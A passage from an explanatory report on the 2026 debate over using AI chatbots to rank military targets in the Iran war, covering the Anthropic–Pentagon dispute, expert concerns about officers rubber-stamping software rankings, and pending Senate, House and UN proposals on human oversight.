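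*AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) recounts the public argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 26 February that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies and objected only in "a narrow set of cases". Senior Pentagon officials answered that they did not intend to use AI for domestic surveillance and that people would always oversee unmanned weapons, but they would not let a company impose these limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said, "We won't have any BigTech company decide Americans' civil liberties."

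The two sides described similar limits but disagreed over who could enforce them. Anthropic said the Pentagon's compromise contained legal language that would let the department disregard the safeguards "at will". Hegseth called the company's stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles".

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Lee explains that this penalty is usually for foreign adversaries and stops a company from doing business with the Pentagon and its partners. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, arguing among other things that it violated due process and the company's right to free speech. Krumins and Ligon reported that Anthropic's case in a federal appeals court was still open in November.

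Anthropic objected to much less military work than the fierce dispute suggests. Neither of its restrictions would have stopped an officer from asking Claude to rank targets in Iran. In the official's example, people check the list before anyone fires, so the software is not a fully autonomous weapon, and listing Iranian launchers does not involve surveillance of Americans. During the negotiations, Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would oppose using Claude to shoot down missiles in a nuclear war, and Amodei reportedly said no.

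Anthropic's restriction is harder to apply when officers review targets so quickly that they approve whatever the software ranks first. The result is close to a machine choosing the target, but the restriction depends on whether a person takes part and sets no standard for how carefully that person must review the target.

OpenAI said that its agreement of 28 February ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Using AI to rank targets would satisfy both conditions if people checked the ranking.

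xAI's model is the clearest case, because Stanley's sworn declaration in June listed targeting among the missions for which the Pentagon had deployed Grok. xAI's terms therefore can't forbid targeting work in general, and there is no sign that they single out ranking. Palantir could hardly forbid it either, since it built the software in which officers approve and prioritise targets.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced deals with seven companies: SpaceX (by then xAI's owner), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It said the deals would "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". Google had decided to leave Project Maven after its employees protested in 2018.

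### Hegseth's testimony to the Senate

Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 April that the advantage of AI applied to "domain awareness, targeting cycles, you name it", according to Lee. He thereby confirmed on the record that AI had a role somewhere in the targeting cycle, but not that it ranked targets, which is only one stage of that cycle.

Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked him to "reconfirm what it is you plan to use this technology for". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, brought up the school and said she had not yet heard him promise that AI would not make "final targeting determinations".

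Hegseth assured the committee that "humans make decisions," which comes close to answering Gillibrand. But neither his assurance nor Cooper's promise in March covers the order in which software lists the targets.

President Trump had made a similar promise in early April, telling Time magazine that he would not allow AI to make lethal decisions. "It's a decision that a president has to make," he said. No president could personally decide on about 340 targets a day, so in practice the promise must mean that officers decide.

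Gregory Allen, who helped write the Pentagon's current AI policy, defended it in the same article. He said the policy does not ban new autonomous weapons but subjects them to extra technical and procedural scrutiny, and he believed it was effective against misuse. He also gave an example of how a language model can help an officer: it can report that certain aircraft or artillery are in range and recommend which should strike. In that example, someone has already picked the target, and the model helps choose the weapon. The extra scrutiny he described applies to weapons, so it does little to address the use of a chatbot to rank targets.

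### Is speed worth it?

From May to July the argument was mainly about speed. In May the Arms Control Association wrote that military officers see the speed of MSS in selecting and reselecting targets as a distinct advantage, because it lets them disable Iranian forces faster than Iran can rebuild them. Cooper had said that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

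Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for ethical use of AI, called this dangerous. She said speed was "really a cover for indiscriminate targeting when you consider how inaccurate these models are". She also worried that militaries could use their reliance on AI to avoid accountability for mistakes.

Khlaaf's claim about accuracy is hard to test, because the published figures for Maven are from 2024 and nobody outside the military has newer ones. Her concern about accountability has more support. Months after the school strike, the Pentagon had published neither its investigation nor an error rate for the software, so outsiders could not tell how much people and the software were each at fault.

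The Arms Control Association quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British policy institute, on the narrower worry that approval "could end up just being a mere formality" if people simply rely on what the machine tells them. This could happen even with accurate software, and perhaps more easily, because an officer who has seen 200 good recommendations has less reason to look closely at the next one.

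Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, made the comment closest to the official's example. He spoke on a panel about three months into the war with Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, and Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official. The Council on Foreign Relations published the transcript as *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*.

Shanahan was fairly relaxed about using the newest language models for mundane work such as drafting an order. But he said that using them for "target prioritization or course-of-action development" required serious thought about users relying too much on the results. He would have preferred a period of experiments away from combat. He said the companies themselves had advised the Pentagon to evaluate the models independently, and he was not convinced that the Pentagon was doing so before using them in war.

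Shanahan also said that commanders start pressing for more targets after about two weeks of working through the planned ones. With AI supplying candidates, they can ask for many more, and he worried that staff would begin "rubber-stamping" them. A senior commander normally decides which proposed targets to strike, and the whole process may take only a few minutes for targets that turn up at short notice.

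Feldstein asked how long a meaningful review takes and suggested that 1,000 strikes in a day left about 70 seconds for each. That figure is too low, since even a single reviewer working all 24 hours would have about 86 seconds per strike. His stronger point was that he did not know the error rate in Iran, and that the information was either classified or did not exist. He wanted the military to check afterwards whether the targets the software generated had been legitimate.

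Shanahan strongly agreed and asked for measurements of how well people do alone, how well the software does alone, and how well the two do together. The third can't be worked out from the other two. Suppose analysts misidentify 5 targets in 100 and the software misidentifies 8. Together they might get only 2 wrong, if the analysts catch most of the software's mistakes, or 8, if they accept all of its identifications. Shanahan also warned against holding machines to a standard that people don't meet, since intelligence analysts have biases too.

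He did not think AI had caused the school strike, though he said he had few facts. He guessed that people had missed a mistake in an old database, and he hoped AI could one day flag such mistakes by checking sources like Google Maps. McAuliffe said the best practice is to have a different unit assess the damage from the one that carried out the strike.

Other retired officers were more comfortable with AI in targeting. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction was "between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". He thinks what matters is whether commanders retain appropriate human judgment. Joseph Votel wanted AI in target selection because his analysts at CENTCOM could never read everything.

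Under Deptula's test, a chatbot that ranks targets counts as support if a commander can change the ranking. The test is easy to pass, because a commander nearly always can, but it is less useful for telling whether anyone does. A command could find out by recording how often officers move a target up or down the list. If they almost never did, checking a sample of the entries would show whether the software was very good or the review was very weak.

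Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, had pressed his superiors to investigate a deadly American airstrike in Syria. He told Task & Purpose that data quality and robust validation were essential, as well as appropriate human oversight.

CSIS argued that the software could speed up targeting without a loss of rigour, although it had no current accuracy figure to support this. In July Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argued that similar tools could also help supply artillery units with ammunition and shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning air strikes, while maintaining human judgment. Faster targeting makes ammunition supply more urgent because guns use up their stocks sooner. Among their illustrative examples of what such systems do for different users, one was to give a corps-level officer the likely threats and the "priority for engagement". This doesn't show that MSS did so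 in Iran.

Unlike Shanahan, who wanted the newest models to go through experiments before combat, they recommended putting decision-support tools into command centres during real operations, so that users gain experience and engineers get feedback. Their approach would probably uncover practical faults sooner. In ammunition supply, a fault might send a lorry to the wrong battery. The case for testing first is much stronger for target ranking, where a fault may harm civilians.

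### The bills of June 2026

Several senators, nearly all Democrats, introduced bills on military AI in June. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) set out the basic complaint in a letter to the House and Senate armed services committees, saying that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person "without real human control".

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that told the Pentagon to clear away needless obstacles to fielding AI quickly. It also gave the department 90 days to write a new version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a Senate proposal that would effectively override the memorandum by writing the existing directive's requirement for human oversight into law.

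Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, proposed the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which the Senate referred to its armed services committee on 4 June. The bill would cover any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates, a phrase broad enough to include a chatbot that ranks targets. Commanders would have to be able to understand, supervise and stop the system. The Pentagon would have to keep records of target selection data, the system's logic and operators' actions so reviewers could examine an attack afterwards. However, many of these duties would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several refer specifically to a weapon system.

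Kelly's bill would also create a central collection of incident reports, modelled on the systems that airlines and pilots use to report near misses. Staff would have to report cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent, even if no strike followed. For example, if an analyst removed a clinic that software had ranked first on a target list, other commands could learn of the error before it killed anyone. Today, only the analyst's own office might hear of it. The bill would also establish a civilian-harm office in the Pentagon, where Hegseth's department had cut such work.

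Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, refers to ranking most directly. It covers systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". A named commander would be accountable for every attack, however much AI had contributed to it. The software would also have to show users information about the quality and sufficiency of its data. With that information, someone might have learned in February that the Minab record was old.

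But the same sentence limits the bill to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A system that prioritises selected targets can count as semi-autonomous, but it must still be a weapon system, which the bill does not define. MSS with a chatbot only produces a list, and people then send the aircraft. A court or a Pentagon lawyer could read Schiff's bill as covering a missile that ranks the ships in front of it but not the planning software that ranked the port.

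Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, senior Democrats on defence, introduced another bill on 8 June (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would have the Pentagon sort autonomous weapons and supporting AI into two levels of risk. A weapon belongs in Level 1 if it poses little or no risk to life "should the system fail to act as designed".

This test suits a drone that veers off course better than it suits a ranking of targets. A chatbot could work exactly as its developers intended and still put an outdated record at the top of the list. The danger then comes from the data and from how people use the answer, so a test for malfunctions alone might miss it.

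Senator Gillibrand's bill, introduced on 2 June 2026, would regulate "high-consequence" uses of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The defense secretary would decide which uses qualify, so the bill would cover target ranking only if Hegseth or a successor chose to include it.

| Proposal | Would it cover a chatbot that ranks targets? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | No | Announced in March |
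| Gillibrand | If the defense secretary designates that use | Introduced 2 June |
| Kelly | Probably, though several duties refer to weapons | Partly included in the Senate defence bill |
| Schiff | Probably not, unless the chatbot is part of a weapon system | Referred to committee 8 June |
| Coons and Reed | Probably, but its risk levels are written for weapons | Largely included in the Senate defence bill |

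The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted the Coons and Reed text and substantial parts of Kelly's into its annual defence bill. Senator Kelly's office (2026) listed "ultimate human responsibility" among his successes. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it, objecting to its cost of $1.15 trillion and saying of the Pentagon, "We cannot write them another blank check".

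Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Whether the ban would cover a target ranking that humans review therefore depends on what counts as appropriate.

In ARI's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco welcomed the draft's requirements for the Pentagon to verify AI models and collect reports of their failures. But the Pentagon's office of operational testing would do the checking, and it would have to test more software with far fewer people. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon had asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

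The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would tell the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. The earlier subcommittee draft refers to systems that "recommend" decisions. That describes a target-ranking chatbot better than any of the Senate wording does, but the Pentagon would write the rules.

### From the September hearing to December

Human Rights Watch had asked for a hearing in March. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held one on 16 September. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists the hosts as James McGovern, a Democrat, and Chris Smith, a Republican. The commission examines human rights but has no power over the Pentagon and does not write defence bills.

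According to Oliverio, witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI had shaped. The witnesses included Feldstein and representatives of Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. None of the five listed witnesses was from the Pentagon, CENTCOM or Palantir, so nobody who ran the software testified.

On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to keep strong rules in the final defence bill. On 2 November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) listed questions for Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Congress evidently still lacked much of the information its members had begun requesting in March.

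Later that month Feldstein also questioned whether AI targeting had worked. He told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war had not proved them right. At the time, Iran was still striking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Feldstein said the software was built to produce as many valuable targets as possible and does not address whether striking more of them leads to success.

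Shanahan had said much the same in June about the boast of 1,000 targets a day. "Maybe you only need to hit ten targets," he said, if those were the ten that would bring down the regime. This is an argument about ranking. A chatbot can put bridges above barracks if a commander tells it that supply lines matter most, but that won't help if the commander is wrong about how to win the war. The war's outcome is weak evidence of how good any ranking was, since a perfectly ordered list could have failed for the same reason.

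O'Connor also spoke to Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm. Lewis thought the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilians often died because nobody had challenged false assumptions, and AI that copies existing procedures can make such errors faster. He added that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. CENTCOM had by then obtained some from Palantir, but only after the school strike.

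By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In early December the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page still listed no final compromise text. None of the proposals on AI in targeting had become law, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse.

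### Other governments and the United Nations

Iran's ambassador to the UN, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the Security Council on 24 November that technology should serve only peaceful purposes, and condemned the use of AI "as an instrument of aggression" in the American and Israeli attacks of 2025 and 2026. Most of Iran's own attack drones ran on preset instructions without AI, but McAuliffe told the CFR panel that there were apparently credible reports of Russia supplying Iran with improved versions that had some AI.

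In September, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran blamed the United States for not verifying that the school was a military objective. The duty to verify applies regardless of how the school got on the target list.

Governments have spent far more effort debating rules for weapons that choose their own targets. Klare writes that rights groups and many governments wanted a binding international ban on these weapons, which the United States, Israel and Russia opposed. The US government argued that its own measures, notably Directive 3000.09, were enough. On 21 November governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write the text and that governments left open whether it will be binding.

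Those rules may well not cover a chatbot that ranks targets. An autonomous weapon usually means one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The chatbot does not fire anything, and in the procedure the official described, people check its answer and a commander approves the strike. A state could therefore accept a complete ban on autonomous weapons and still rank targets this way.

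The negotiators could still address target ranking indirectly. Shanahan noted that diplomats often speak of "meaningful human control" where the Pentagon speaks of appropriate human judgment. If the Geneva text required meaningful control over every attack, governments would have to say whether an officer exercises it by approving the top entry on a machine's list after a few seconds. They would not have to decide this if the text required control only over weapons that act alone.
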